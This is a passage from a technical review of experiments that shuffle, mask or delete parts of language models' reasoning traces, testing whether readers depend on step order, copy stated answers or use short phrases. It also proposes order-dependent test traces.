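The base model was not one of the three models that supplied traces, so it must have been reading another model's text, presumably the tuned OLMo's. The comparison therefore shows that a base model can use a shuffled trace, but it doesn't test whether a base model could write a trace that stays this useful when shuffled.

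### Restoring a few words at a time

Wang and Wei's block shuffles cover the territory between scrambled words and whole sentences. Their eight pairings of writer and reader are labelled A to H. Besides MMLU-Pro, with its 1,500 questions per condition, they used MATH-Hard, a set of difficult competition problems with open-ended answers, where the margins of error imply about 600. Pairings D and H show how much the results can vary:

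| Accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro: D | MMLU-Pro: H | MATH-Hard: D | MATH-Hard: H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 49.9 | 28.0 | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Words in random order | 69.6 | 50.5 | 36.8 | 28.3 |
| Blocks of 3 words | 78.3 | 67.4 | 57.3 | 43.7 |
| Blocks of 5 words | 81.3 | 73.1 | 65.7 | 58.0 |
| Blocks of 20 words | 83.8 | 81.7 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Sentences in random order | 83.5 | 80.2 | 70.8 | 79.7 |
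| Intact trace | 84.2 | 82.9 | 72.3 | 76.7 |

Sentence shuffling lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro in all eight pairings, by between 0.1 and 2.7 points. The 0.7-point drop in pairing D means little on its own, because each figure has a margin of about two points either way. If shuffling made no difference and the pairings were independent, the chance of all eight changing in the same direction would be 1 in 128. They probably aren't independent, because several have almost identical no-trace scores and so seem to share a reader. The most natural interpretation is still that sentence order helps on MMLU-Pro, by about a point. There is no such pattern on MATH-Hard, where accuracy fell in three pairings, stayed the same in one and rose in four, including a gain of 4.1 points in pairing F.

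Word order inside sentences matters far more than the order of the sentences, and keeping just a few consecutive words together often recovers much of the accuracy lost to scrambling. On the gap-recovery scale, where 0 is the accuracy with scrambled words and 1 the accuracy with shuffled sentences, blocks of three words bring pairing D to 0.63 on MMLU-Pro and 0.60 on MATH-Hard. The same blocks bring pairing H to 0.57 and 0.30. On MATH-Hard, H needs blocks of five words to pass the halfway point, at 0.58. Wang and Wei found that blocks of three words or fewer were enough to recover half the gap in every pairing on MMLU-Pro, but four of the eight pairings needed blocks of five on MATH-Hard.

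They attribute this to mathematics needing local combinations of quantities, operators and intermediate expressions. In the number-base problem, "divides 56" fits into a block of three words, but the identity 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56 takes nine if we split at the spaces, and a block that contains only part of it may be useless or misleading. In pairing H, even 20-word blocks that cut through sentences give lower accuracy on MATH-Hard than whole sentences in random order (73.7% compared with 79.7%).

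Gap recovery is unreliable when the gap is very small. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, pairing B scores 92.4% with scrambled words and 93.0% with shuffled sentences, a gap of 0.6 points. Blocks of two words score 92.9% and blocks of three score 92.7%, so gap recovery drops from 0.83 to 0.50 even though the blocks are longer. All of these differences are well within the margin of error of 1.3 points.

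Scrambling the words lowers pairing D's score on MATH-Hard by about 35 points, but it doesn't lower OLMo's or DeepSeek's scores on AIME in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Both tests consist of competition mathematics, so the subject matter can't explain the difference. It must come from the readers or from how the traces are written, for instance how often they repeat their answers.

### Deleting sentences, isolating them and shuffling them

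Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *The illusion of reasoning*, measured how often a model's answer changes, regardless of whether the answer is correct. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks, including sentiment classification (labeling short film reviews positive or negative) and GSM8K (a set of grade-school math problems).

Each model first answered a question with step-by-step reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty split the reasoning into sentences and dropped any shorter than 15 characters. If n sentences remained, they questioned the model another 2n + 3 times: n times with one sentence missing, n times with one sentence alone, and three times with the sentences in random order. They calculated two measures from the first two sets of answers.

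- *Step necessity* is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer.
- *Step sufficiency* is the share of sentences that lead to the original answer when the model sees only that sentence of the reasoning.

For the review "very, very slow", the model MiniMax-M2.5 wrote nine sentences of reasoning. Four of them were necessary (44%), meaning that removing any one of the four changed the model's verdict. Six were sufficient (67%), meaning that each was enough on its own to produce the verdict.

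The following table compares the effect of removing one sentence with that of shuffling them all:

| Answers that change (%) | Sentiment: one sentence removed | Sentiment: shuffled | GSM8K: one sentence removed | GSM8K: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8 | 22.4 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3 | 5.2 | 10.9 | 9.4 |
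| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 38.1 | 28.4 | 26.8 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4 | 18.1 | 88.7 | 90.8 |

GPT-5.4's 0.1% on sentiment is weak evidence that the order of steps doesn't matter, because the prompt for these tests contains the review, and GPT-5.4 hardly needs the reasoning steps to tell whether a short review is favourable. The same problem affects sufficiency. The prompt tells the model to judge only by the one sentence, then prints the review directly below it, so GPT-5.4's sufficiency of 98.2% may show only that it can classify film reviews.

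On GSM8K, shuffling DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning changed only 2.7% of its answers. The model's accuracy was 55 points higher with reasoning than when it had to answer directly, so the reasoning helped, and it wrote seven sentences on average, enough for a shuffle to disturb. Claude Opus has a similar rate, but its result is less informative because it wrote an average of 2.8 sentences on these problems. A random ordering of two sentences matches the original half the time, and of three sentences one time in six, so some of its reasoning probably stayed in the original order.

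Steps can be connected even when necessity is low. In the number-base argument, most steps depend on others, but deleting any single step may leave the answer unchanged, because F states the sum and a reader without F can work it out from E. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that this kind of redundancy could make genuine reasoning look decorative, their term for steps that don't affect the answer. They argue that high sufficiency counts against this possibility, but that argument is weak when the model can see the question. *CRoS* points out that deleting a step removes information as well as breaking the sequence, so either could explain a changed answer.

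Shuffling avoids that difficulty, but here it lacks a baseline, because none of the 2n + 3 questions has all the sentences in their original order. We don't know how many answers would have changed just because the prompt was new or the short sentences had been removed. This may be why several models look more sensitive to order on sentiment than on mathematics. Shuffling changed 22.4% of Claude Opus's sentiment verdicts and 2.4% of its answers on GSM8K, even though remarks about a film review rarely build on one another. Some reviews are borderline, so a slightly different prompt could change the verdict.

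Basu and Chakraborty also studied attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it computes the next one, in three small models. Using 50 examples per task, they measured how much attention to the reasoning declined between the early and late layers. In Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, it declined by 26% with the sentences in order and 19% with them shuffled. They interpret this difference as a sign that the model processes what the sentences mean, but it is more direct evidence that the model registers their order, since both versions contain the same sentences. Yet removing a sentence changed only about 5% of this model's answers on GSM8K.

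### The figures for o4-mini

The largest reported effect was on o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Basu and Chakraborty found that shuffling changed 91% of its answers on sentiment and 84% on GSM8K. They attribute strong dependence on steps to reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward for good answers. If these figures are right, o4-mini comes closer than any other model in these experiments to following the chain of steps.

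The sentiment figure can't mean that. There are only two possible verdicts, so even a model that learned nothing from the shuffled text and guessed would match its original verdict about half the time. To change 91% of its verdicts, o4-mini would have to reverse them systematically, calling a review negative because it had called it positive before. Its sufficiency result on the same task is even stranger, since o4-mini supposedly reached its original verdict 1.6% of the time when given the review and one sentence of its own reasoning.

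Unreadable outputs explain both figures much better. Basu and Chakraborty extract a sentiment verdict by looking for the last positive or negative keyword in the output, and state no rule for refusals, empty outputs or outputs without such a keyword. Suppose these count as different from the original answer. If a share u of the outputs is unreadable and the rest are no better than coin flips, the share of answers that appear to change is

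u + (1 − u)/2.

This equals 91% when u is 82%. For sufficiency, the corresponding share is (1 − u)/2, which equals 1.6% when u is about 97%. With the review visible, the readable verdicts would surely be better than coin flips, so even more of the outputs would have to be unreadable.

Such outputs have two likely sources, a content filter and a token limit. Basu and Chakraborty ran o4-mini through Microsoft's Azure service, and for a different experiment they switched it from film reviews to GSM8K to avoid Azure's content filter, which could also have blocked reviews in the shuffling test. They also had to set a limit on completion tokens, which for this family of models covers both the hidden reasoning and the visible answer. The reasoning could use up a limit suited to a one-word reply before the reply begins.

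Other results in the study also raise the possibility of parsing errors. When Basu and Chakraborty asked Kimi-K2.5 for a verdict without visible reasoning, its accuracy on sentiment was 0% with some prompts. They conclude that Kimi can't do the task without writing out its steps, but random guessing would score about 50%. In a synthetic test with reviews containing a single emotional keyword, MiniMax-M2.5 had a step necessity of 100%, which again means that it either reversed its verdict every time or produced something the parser couldn't read. Basu and Chakraborty did catch one parsing error, in a news-classification task. Correcting it raised Claude Opus's accuracy from 27% to 86% and cut its step necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

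The summary score makes the problem worse. It multiplies necessity by one minus sufficiency, so that a high score means a model needs every step and can't manage with just one. A model that gives a readable first answer and then only blank outputs would get a perfect score, because its necessity would be 1 and its sufficiency 0.

The 84% on GSM8K passes the same test, because a guess at a number will almost never match the original, but it is still hard to believe. If the prompt follows the sentiment template, o4-mini can see the problem, and grade-school problems are easy for it. For the 84% to be right, shuffled reasoning would have to stop the model from solving problems it could solve with no reasoning supplied. Nemotron-Ultra's 90.8% deserves similar caution, because that model originally got only 43% of the GSM8K problems right.

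Independent evidence on reasoning models is also hard to reconcile with such extreme dependence on individual steps. Basu and Chakraborty report that removing a sentence changed more than 91% of the answers of two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that interventions on a single step almost never meaningfully affected whether the model could recover the correct answer. The paper suggests that reasoning traces are redundant, so a model can get what it needs from other steps. Differences in tasks and models may explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

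This makes the 91% unusable as a measure of order dependence and the 84% doubtful, but it doesn't prove that o4-mini ignores order. Basu and Chakraborty kept the raw outputs, so they could settle the matter by counting how many contain an answer.

### Where order matters

How much a task depends on sequential logic is a poor predictor of how much shuffling hurts. Competition problems require long derivations in which most steps rest on earlier ones, yet shuffling lines on AIME 2025 had no detectable effect. Whether a piece of text keeps its meaning when it moves seems to matter more. A line such as "So b + 7 divides 56" makes the same claim anywhere in a trace. Scrambling words hurts so much on MATH-Hard because it splits equations into pieces that lose their meaning when moved.

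The effect of a line of code often depends on its position. Suppose a four-line program sets a total to zero, starts a loop over some numbers, adds each number to the total, and then prints it. If the line that sets the total to zero moves to just before the last line, the program always prints zero, even though all four lines are intact. If the traces for programming problems contain drafts of code, shuffling their lines destroys information that survives a line shuffle in mathematics.

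The form of the answer could also be responsible. The reader has to produce only a number on AIME 2025 and a letter on GPQA-Diamond. On CodeElo it has to write a whole program in the right order, so a reader that interprets every line of the shuffled trace correctly can still fail to assemble the program. Chen and colleagues' results don't separate this explanation from the previous one. An experimenter could separate them by shuffling only the prose in a trace and leaving the drafts of code intact, or by asking the reader for a short fact about the solution instead of the whole program.

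The model reading the trace also makes a difference, though it is hard to say how much. On code, DeepSeek lost the least and the OLMo base model lost the most. But DeepSeek and the tuned OLMo each read their own traces, and DeepSeek's may be easier to follow out of order. Giving every model the same traces would settle this. Wang and Wei's mixed pairings partly do this, but on multiple-choice questions and mathematics, where sentence order has so little effect that the models hardly differ.

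## Why accuracy can survive shuffling

A model could answer correctly from a shuffled trace for several reasons. It may copy the answer from the text. The trace may repeat itself so much that no single line has to be in the right place. The model may infer the order of the steps from their wording, or it may need only short phrases, which a line shuffle leaves whole. More than one of these explanations can be true. Researchers have tested them by masking, deleting or replacing parts of traces.

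### Copying the answer

Chen and colleagues replaced every occurrence of the correct answer in GPT-OSS-120B's AIME traces with black squares. The model's accuracy when forced to answer fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. Shuffling the lines as well reduced it only slightly further, to 71.3%, so the model can tolerate shuffling even when the trace doesn't show the answer.

The model may copy the answer more than 18% of the time, because masking measures only how often it needs the stated answer. In the number-base trace, masking turns "21+49 = 70" into "21+49 = ■", which leaves one addition to do. A model that copies the answer whenever it can, and does the last sum when it can't, would produce the same results.

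In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a stronger model's trace a weaker model needs to see before it first answers correctly. They split traces from three stronger models into ten segments each and gave four weaker models the first segment, then the first two, and so on. On AIME, when the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88% came before that point.

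These results suggest that forced readers on AIME mostly extract a stated answer. They are consistent with GPT-OSS's 73.3% on masked traces if the last inputs usually appear in the same segment as the answer, as in "21+49 = 70". Masking the answer leaves 21 and 49 for the reader to add, but cutting the trace off before that segment removes them too. Cheng and colleagues' readers were also much smaller than GPT-OSS, with at most 8 billion parameters.

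Results differ on multiple-choice questions. Wang and Wei detected and deleted sentences that declare an answer, such as "therefore the answer is C", which made up 3–11% of the words. For the pairing they report, accuracy showed no statistically significant loss on MMLU-Pro and MedQA, and fell by about half a point on LogiQA, a test of logical reading comprehension. The pattern was the same when they also shuffled the remaining sentences.

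There are two reasons for the difference. First, a multiple-choice question already lists the right answer among its options, so the trace only has to help the reader pick it. Cheng and colleagues found that 64.4% of first correct answers on MMLU-Pro came before the trace stated the answer, and that their readers differed in accuracy even without a trace. An AIME answer is a number that usually appears only in the trace. Second, Chen and colleagues' edit was more thorough. They masked every occurrence of the answer, whereas Wang and Wei's deletion leaves in any sentence that explains why one option is right without declaring it the answer.

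Logic-grid puzzles fall between these cases. On ZebraLogic, where the answer is a table of who owns what, 40.1% of first correct answers came before the complete answer had appeared, though the readers had seen most of its parts by then. Averaged over all first correct answers, 82.8% of the parts had already appeared.

### Copying with false answers in the text

If readers copy, a false answer should mislead them. Chen and colleagues inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." into GPT-OSS's traces once, twice or three times for every occurrence of the true answer:

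| Accuracy on AIME 2025 (%) | No false answers | 1× | 2× | 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact trace | 91.3 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 91.3 |
| Lines shuffled | 90.9 | 90.0 | 87.3 | 86.3 |
| Words shuffled | 62.2 | 61.5 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| Letters removed, words shuffled | 37.3 | 35.3 | 27.0 | 30.3 |

At the highest level, a trace that states 70 seven times would contain 21 copies of the false answer, yet the intact traces lost no accuracy. The model therefore does not simply pick the most frequent candidate. Chen and colleagues go further and propose that the numerical relations in a trace suppress false candidates.

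The test is too easy to establish that, because the false answer is the same for all 30 problems, looks like a placeholder, and doesn't follow from any calculation in the trace. A reader could ignore it for any of those reasons and still copy the true answer from a line such as "21+49 = 70". A harder decoy for this problem would be 84, the sum of 28 and 56, which someone would get by forgetting to subtract 7 from each value of b + 7.

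The shuffled traces were also less accurate than the intact ones, by 4.6 points at the highest level, or about 1.8 standard errors if we treat the traces as independent. The difference could be chance, but it would make sense if the original order helps a reader tell which of two competing answers is final.

Plausible false results can mislead models. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took a correct trace for 38,697,082 × 4,133,991 and changed one digit of the product, from 159,973,388,714,262 to 159,973,389,714,262. DeepSeek-R1, which had solved the problem correctly, then adopted the altered product. On a handful of word problems with one altered digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao were scored as fully adopting the false result, and o3-mini as fully resisting it. Models detected larger discrepancies more often. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Cui and colleagues replaced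 the true result instead of leaving it beside the false one, and they let the models reason before answering. Their sample was also very small, but it shows that a model unaffected by 123 may still be misled by a number that is nearly right.

Other experiments show that a model's final answer can differ from the conclusion in its reasoning trace. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6 in a model's reasoning and let the model continue. In one example, the error led to a conclusion of $20 in the trace, but the model gave the correct final answer, $18. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave the right final answer after a wrong conclusion in the trace on 55–78% of grade-school problems with planted errors. The pattern persisted when Phan and colleagues hid the question, so the models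 weren't simply solving the problem again from the start.

These models could redo the faulty step because they wrote out their final answers freely, which a model forced to answer directly from the trace can't do. Recovery was also rare when no errors were planted. The 8-billion-parameter model got both the trace and the answer wrong on 15.6% of grade-school problems, and got the answer right despite a wrong trace on only 1.9%.

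A correct solution in the trace doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) inserted full correct solutions into unfinished traces as if the model had written them. In one case, the model still almost always settled on a wrong answer. On AIME, copying probably accounts for much of what forced readers do with an unmasked trace, but which number a model copies seems to depend partly on the surrounding text.

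### Repetition and overlapping cues

The number-base trace derives its main condition several times and states the answer seven times, so a shuffle can't put every copy in an unhelpful place. Even before shuffling, the answer often appears early. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models trained on traces written without knowledge of the answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, about 36% of these models' traces mentioned the correct answer in the first fifth. Some of these mentions are probably coincidences, since a small number like 2 can appear early for other reasons.

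To find out what a trace can lose before order starts to matter, Chen and colleagues combined several kinds of masking with line shuffling. They also ran each combination with the question removed, so that the reader had nothing but the trace:

| GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025 (%) | With question: in order | With question: shuffled | No question: in order | No question: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
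| Nothing masked | 91.3 | 90.9 | 89.3 | 91.3 |
| Answer masked | 73.3 | 71.3 | 63.7 | 65.7 |
| Letters masked | 96.0 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 54.0 |
| Letters and answer masked | 68.1 | 51.8 | 18.8 | 3.6 |
| Digits masked | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When the question is visible, shuffling lowers accuracy by 0.4 points with nothing masked, 2.0 with the answer masked, 5.4 with the letters masked, and 16.3 with both masked. Without the question or the letters, it lowers accuracy by 38.8 points. The 16-point loss is about four standard errors if the traces are independent, but fewer if results cluster by problem. The 39-point loss would be nearly four standard errors even if the 300 traces were only as informative as 30 independent ones.

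Masking the letters in the traces raised accuracy to 96.0%, and shuffling the masked traces then lowered it to 90.6%, so the effect of order is 5.4 points. Chen and colleagues describe the shuffled, masked traces as almost lossless because they score only 0.7 points below untouched traces, but that comparison combines the effects of masking and shuffling.

Masking letters removes useful information along with padding. The line "Thus b+7 can be 28 or 56" becomes "■■■■ ■+7 ■■■ ■■ 28 ■■ 56", which loses the variable, the "thus" and the "or". In an ordinary trace, both the words and the position of a line indicate whether a number is a conclusion, and either cue may be enough. Once the letters are masked, the reader has to rely more on position, and shuffling removes that cue too.

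This explains the 39-point loss without assuming that the model follows the argument. If the lines are in order, a reader given only bare numbers and no question can do well by taking a number near the end. The 16-point loss is harder to explain this way, because the answer is masked and the reader has to calculate it. Position could still help by showing which numbers go into the last calculation.

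Deleting the letters instead of masking them gave similar results, with accuracy of 90.0% in order and 83.3% shuffled. Deleting the answer as well lowered accuracy to 58.7% in order and 46.7% shuffled. All these results come from one model on 30 problems. Because AIME answers are numbers, masking every digit also masks the answer and every quantity needed to calculate it, so the zeros in the last row don't show how the model uses numbers.

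### Restoring the order from content

A reader could also use clues in the text to restore the original order. If one line defines b and another uses it, the definition probably came first. A line that starts with "so" probably follows something, and a line that starts with "wait" probably interrupts something. Masking the letters removes these clues, so we would expect the growing loss of accuracy from shuffling in the table if the reader relies on them. But we would also expect it if the reader looks for a phrase like "the answer is" and never reconstructs the order.

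Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024), in *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, tested whether models can restore shuffled text to its original order, using words instead of steps. They gave LLaMA 2 and Flan-T5 science questions and two facts that together imply the answer. Shuffling the words inside each fact had little effect on accuracy. When asked to put the shuffled words back in order, LLaMA 2 succeeded 10% of the time and Flan-T5 21%, mostly on short sentences. Removing the answer's keywords from the facts lowered accuracy by 14 to 34 points, much more than shuffling did.

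These models could evidently use text that they couldn't unscramble when asked. But restoring the exact word order is harder than working out what a sentence is about, and both models are old. The result is also hard to apply to shuffled lines, because a line keeps its grammar when it moves. Nor does a model reading a trace need to recover the complete order. To finish the number-base problem, it only has to recognise that "b+7 can be 28 or 56" is the result to build on.

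Current models can follow steps in order. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) used a test in which a model has to find the first wrong step in a worked solution. In one task, people repeatedly swap objects, so whether a step is right depends on who held what just before it. GPT-OSS-120B found the error 92.0% of the time in this task and 90.7% of the time in arithmetic with several steps. GPT-4, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, found it 62.3% and 44.0% of the time. GPT-OSS's tolerance of shuffled lines therefore doesn't come from a general inability to use order.

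An experimenter could test restoration directly by giving a model a shuffled trace, asking for the original order of the lines, and separately asking for a forced answer. If restoration explains the preserved accuracy, the model should answer correctly more often on traces it can reorder, even among traces for the same problem. The model should also make more mistakes when the experimenter renames variables so that each line uses its own symbols.

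### Short groups of words

Wang and Wei favour a different explanation, local co-occurrence activation. They argue that most of a trace's usefulness comes from its words and from which words are directly next to each other. This would explain why keeping words in blocks of three recovers much of the accuracy lost by shuffling single words, and why the order of whole sentences hardly matters. They ran several controls to rule out simpler explanations.

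The trace must contribute something more specific than vocabulary from the right field. When Wang and Wei replaced the traces with Wikipedia passages of about the same length on the same topic, found with a standard keyword search, the gain over having no trace was close to zero.

The reader might also be matching words in the trace to words in the options. Deleting words from the trace that also appear in the correct option lowered accuracy only slightly. Replacing them with words from a random wrong option lowered it more, but the reader chose that wrong option only 6–8% of the time. Blind guessing would pick it at least that often on a test like MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. The swap seems to weaken the evidence for the right option without creating much evidence for the wrong one, perhaps because the rest of the trace still contains reasoning against it.

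Wang and Wei tested whether the useful material is concentrated in a summary at the end of the trace by cutting off larger and larger parts of the tail. Accuracy declined almost in a straight line. If only a final summary mattered, accuracy would have dropped sharply once the cut reached it and changed little after that. However, accuracy was averaged over many questions, and the average would also decline smoothly if each trace had one decisive sentence at a random position.

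Finally, models might simply be good at reading scrambled text, though they handled shuffled traces better than shuffled questions. When Wang and Wei shuffled blocks of words in the question instead of the trace, readers needed much longer blocks to recover the same share of the loss. A question's meaning can depend on a "not" or on who did what to whom, while the main point of a trace usually appears more than once.

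Wang and Wei also looked inside one model, using a method called *activation patching*. As a transformer processes text, each layer updates a list of numbers for every token. Wang and Wei ran the model once on a trace with all its words shuffled and once on the same trace split into three-word blocks, shuffling the blocks but keeping the order of the words within them. They then repeated the first run but, at a chosen layer, replaced the numbers for every token in the trace with those from the second run. If this makes the model favour the right answer as strongly as it did in the second run, the numbers copied from that run contain the benefit of keeping three words together.

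Patching any of layers 4 to 12 recovered most of the difference, and patching later layers recovered much less. Within each block, the second and third words mattered more than the first. This fits the idea that in early layers a token's representation takes in information from the tokens just before it, since the first word of a block follows a random word in both runs.

The layer result is less informative than it looks. After an early patch, all later layers use trace representations from the three-word run, so we should expect the model to behave much as it did in that run. Late patches probably have little effect because the model has already moved the relevant information to the position where it writes the answer. The experiment also compares only two ways of scrambling words, on one test with one pairing. It helps explain why phrases matter more than single words, but not how the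 model combines one phrase with another.

That gap limits the whole explanation. Intact short phrases, such as "divides 56" or "answer is 70", would help a model whether it copies the answer, adds up clues or combines statements into an argument. Wang and Wei's controls show where the usable information is and are evidence against topic matching and simple keyword matching, but they don't show that the model reading the trace uses only phrase-level information.

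### Reading a solution and solving a problem

Models are much more sensitive to the order of a problem's premises than to the order of lines in a finished solution. The best-known early evidence is from Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a different group from the Chen and colleagues who shuffled traces. They made up logic problems with rules such as "If A then B" and asked models to prove a conclusion, accepting only fully valid proofs. The order of the rules makes no logical difference. These are the results for proofs that need 12 rules:

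| Valid proofs (%) | Rules in the order of the proof | Rules in an unrelated order (τ = 0) | Rules in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 65.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The models' most common error was usually inventing a fact. They tended to apply the rules in the order listed, and when the next rule didn't yet apply, they often made up the fact it required.

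Chen, Chi and colleagues also reordered the sentences of 220 grade-school math problems without changing the answers. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. These losses show how much an unfavorable order could hurt models from early 2024, but they overstate the effect of a typical reordering because the researchers built the test by searching for orders on which a model failed.

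Later models still show the effect, though less consistently. In *The Curse of Verbalization*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite mathematics problems to present the information either in the order a reference solution uses it or in reverse. The solution-order version raised accuracy for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 on AIME problems. The reversed version usually lowered it, but by less, and GPT-4o did slightly better on reversed AIME problems than on the originals. The share of problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved in most of its attempts differed only marginally between the original and the two rewrites. Part of the gain may come from the rewriting, since putting the facts in solution order hints at how to solve the problem.

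Changing the order of premises can also help some models and hurt others. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises significantly reduced logical fallacies in most of the models it tested. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), putting the specific premise first raised Code Llama 13B's accuracy on one type of inference from 0% to about 80% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's.

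These findings are compatible with models tolerating shuffled traces, because the tasks differ. A model solving a problem must choose which premises to combine and then write a derivation, and each choice affects what it writes next. A finished trace already contains the results of those choices, and a model reading it can use many of them wherever they appear.

On this account, reading a trace becomes more like solving the problem as the trace reveals less, so order should matter more. The masking results fit this only in part. With the question visible, shuffling lowers GPT-OSS's accuracy most when the answer and the letters are both missing. Without the question, accuracy falls 15.2 points when both are missing but 38.8 when only the letters are. The smaller drop may be because GPT-OSS gets only 18.8% right with both missing even when the lines are in order, so its accuracy can't fall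 by more than 18.8 points. The comparison with the premise-order studies is also indirect, because those studies mostly used other models, let them write out their reasoning, and didn't test the same problems.

### Is attention indifferent to order?

Chen and colleagues suggest a cause in the architecture of language models. Attention, they point out, is "near-permutation-equivariant up to positional encoding". To see what this means, write vⱼ for the information that token j offers and aᵢⱼ for the weight that token i gives it. Leaving out some details, attention computes

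zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ,

where each weight depends on how well the contents of tokens i and j match. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If nothing else carried information about position, rearranging the tokens would rearrange the outputs in the same way and change nothing else. This property is called *permutation equivariance*.

Language models make attention depend on token order in two ways. Positional encodings make the attention weights depend on tokens' positions, usually on the distance between them. The causal mask limits each token to attending to itself and earlier tokens.

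The causal mask alone is enough to make order matter. In the first layer of a model with a mask but no positional encodings, the last token of the input adds up information from all the tokens, so their order doesn't affect the result. But every other token adds up information only from itself and the tokens before it. The "56" in "b+7 divides 56" therefore gets a different representation if it follows the derivation than if it opens the trace. From the second layer on, the last token draws on these representations, so its output can depend on the order.

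The shuffling results count against the architectural explanation. Attention works on tokens and doesn't treat lines specially, so if near-equivariance explained the tolerance, shuffling tokens should do about as little harm as shuffling lines. But token shuffling reduced GPT-OSS's accuracy on AIME from 91.33% to 3.33%. A better explanation would be that shuffling lines preserves the distances between tokens within each line, and that models learn in training to use nearby tokens to work out what a statement means and to rely less on how far apart two statements are.

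OLMo's base and tuned versions share the same architecture and pretraining, so comparing them can't show which of the two is responsible. Testing a model without attention would help, such as a recurrent model that reads from left to right and keeps a running summary. If its accuracy held up equally well when the lines were shuffled, attention couldn't be the reason.

The attention architecture lets a model learn to ignore the order of lines but doesn't force it to, and models with attention are often quite sensitive to order in other tasks. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to pick one option from a list. Shuffling the options changed 31.4–54.9% of their answers on MMLU-Pro. Tao found that small models' internal states differ measurably between orderings of the same rules.

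### Traces whose order carries information

Most of these explanations predict the same thing for an ordinary trace: shuffling its lines will do little harm. To separate them, an experimenter needs traces in which the order of the lines changes the correct answer. Arithmetic supplies simple ones. Starting from 3, adding 2 and then doubling gives 10, while doubling and then adding 2 gives 8. The steps contain no clue about which comes first. Giving each result a name puts the clue back:

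| Lines, from top to bottom | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Start with 3. Add 2. Double it. | 10 |
| Start with 3. Double it. Add 2. | 8 |
| a = 3. b = a + 2. c = 2b. (Find c.) | 10 |
| a = 3. c = 2b. b = a + 2. (Find c.) | 10 |

An order-invariant reader must give the same answer to the first two rows, so it gets at least one wrong. A reader that reads the lines once from top to bottom gets the first three right and fails on the last, which uses b before defining it. A reader that gets all four right must connect lines by name where it can and by their order on the page where it can't. No row states its answer or repeats a step, so copying and redundancy can't help. The experimenter would vary the numbers so the reader couldn't recognise particular problems.

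The correct answer has to be the one that follows from the lines in their new order. If someone shuffles the first row into the second and still counts 10 as correct, even a perfect reader will fail, because the information needed to reach 10 is gone. Steps such as "add 2" and "add 5" make a good control, because they look similar to order-dependent steps but give the same result in either order.

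*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) studies *state tracking*, the task of keeping up with something that changes step by step. It compares modular addition, where order doesn't matter, with sequences of rearrangements of five objects, where it does. The models learn these tasks in training instead of reading a finished trace, but the problems would be easy to turn into traces.

Such traces should be short if the reader has to answer immediately. According to *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026), transformers with a fixed number of layers can't solve every problem of this kind exactly at arbitrary length, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. A reader may therefore fail on a long trace because it has too few layers, even if its answers depend on the order of the steps. Before testing different orders,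 the experimenter should find a length at which the reader succeeds on one fixed order.

Shuffling the lines of a reasoning trace can separate a correction from the mistake it corrects. Take the three lines "The sum is 80", "Scrap that" and "The sum is 70". In this order the answer is 70, but if the first and last lines change places, it is 80. A reader that ignores order can't tell which claim "Scrap that" withdraws. Real traces contain many similar corrections, where a model writes "wait" and revises its answer. Accuracy may survive shuffling because the corrected value usually appears many more times than the mistake.

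von Recum and colleagues came close to this test. They inserted wrong steps, false facts and irrelevant text at fixed points in correct traces and let the model that had written the trace continue. The models usually recovered, often after expressing doubt with phrases like "wait" or "let me check". Paraphrasing a trace made such phrases rarer and lowered accuracy. But the models could reason at length after the disruption, and the lines before it stayed in order. Zhou and colleagues also used material in which order is essential: short programs in Befunge, a language whose arrows can make a program run from right to left. GPT-4o predicted the output best when the program ran only from left to right. That experiment asked the model to execute a program, not to read a finished trace of its execution.

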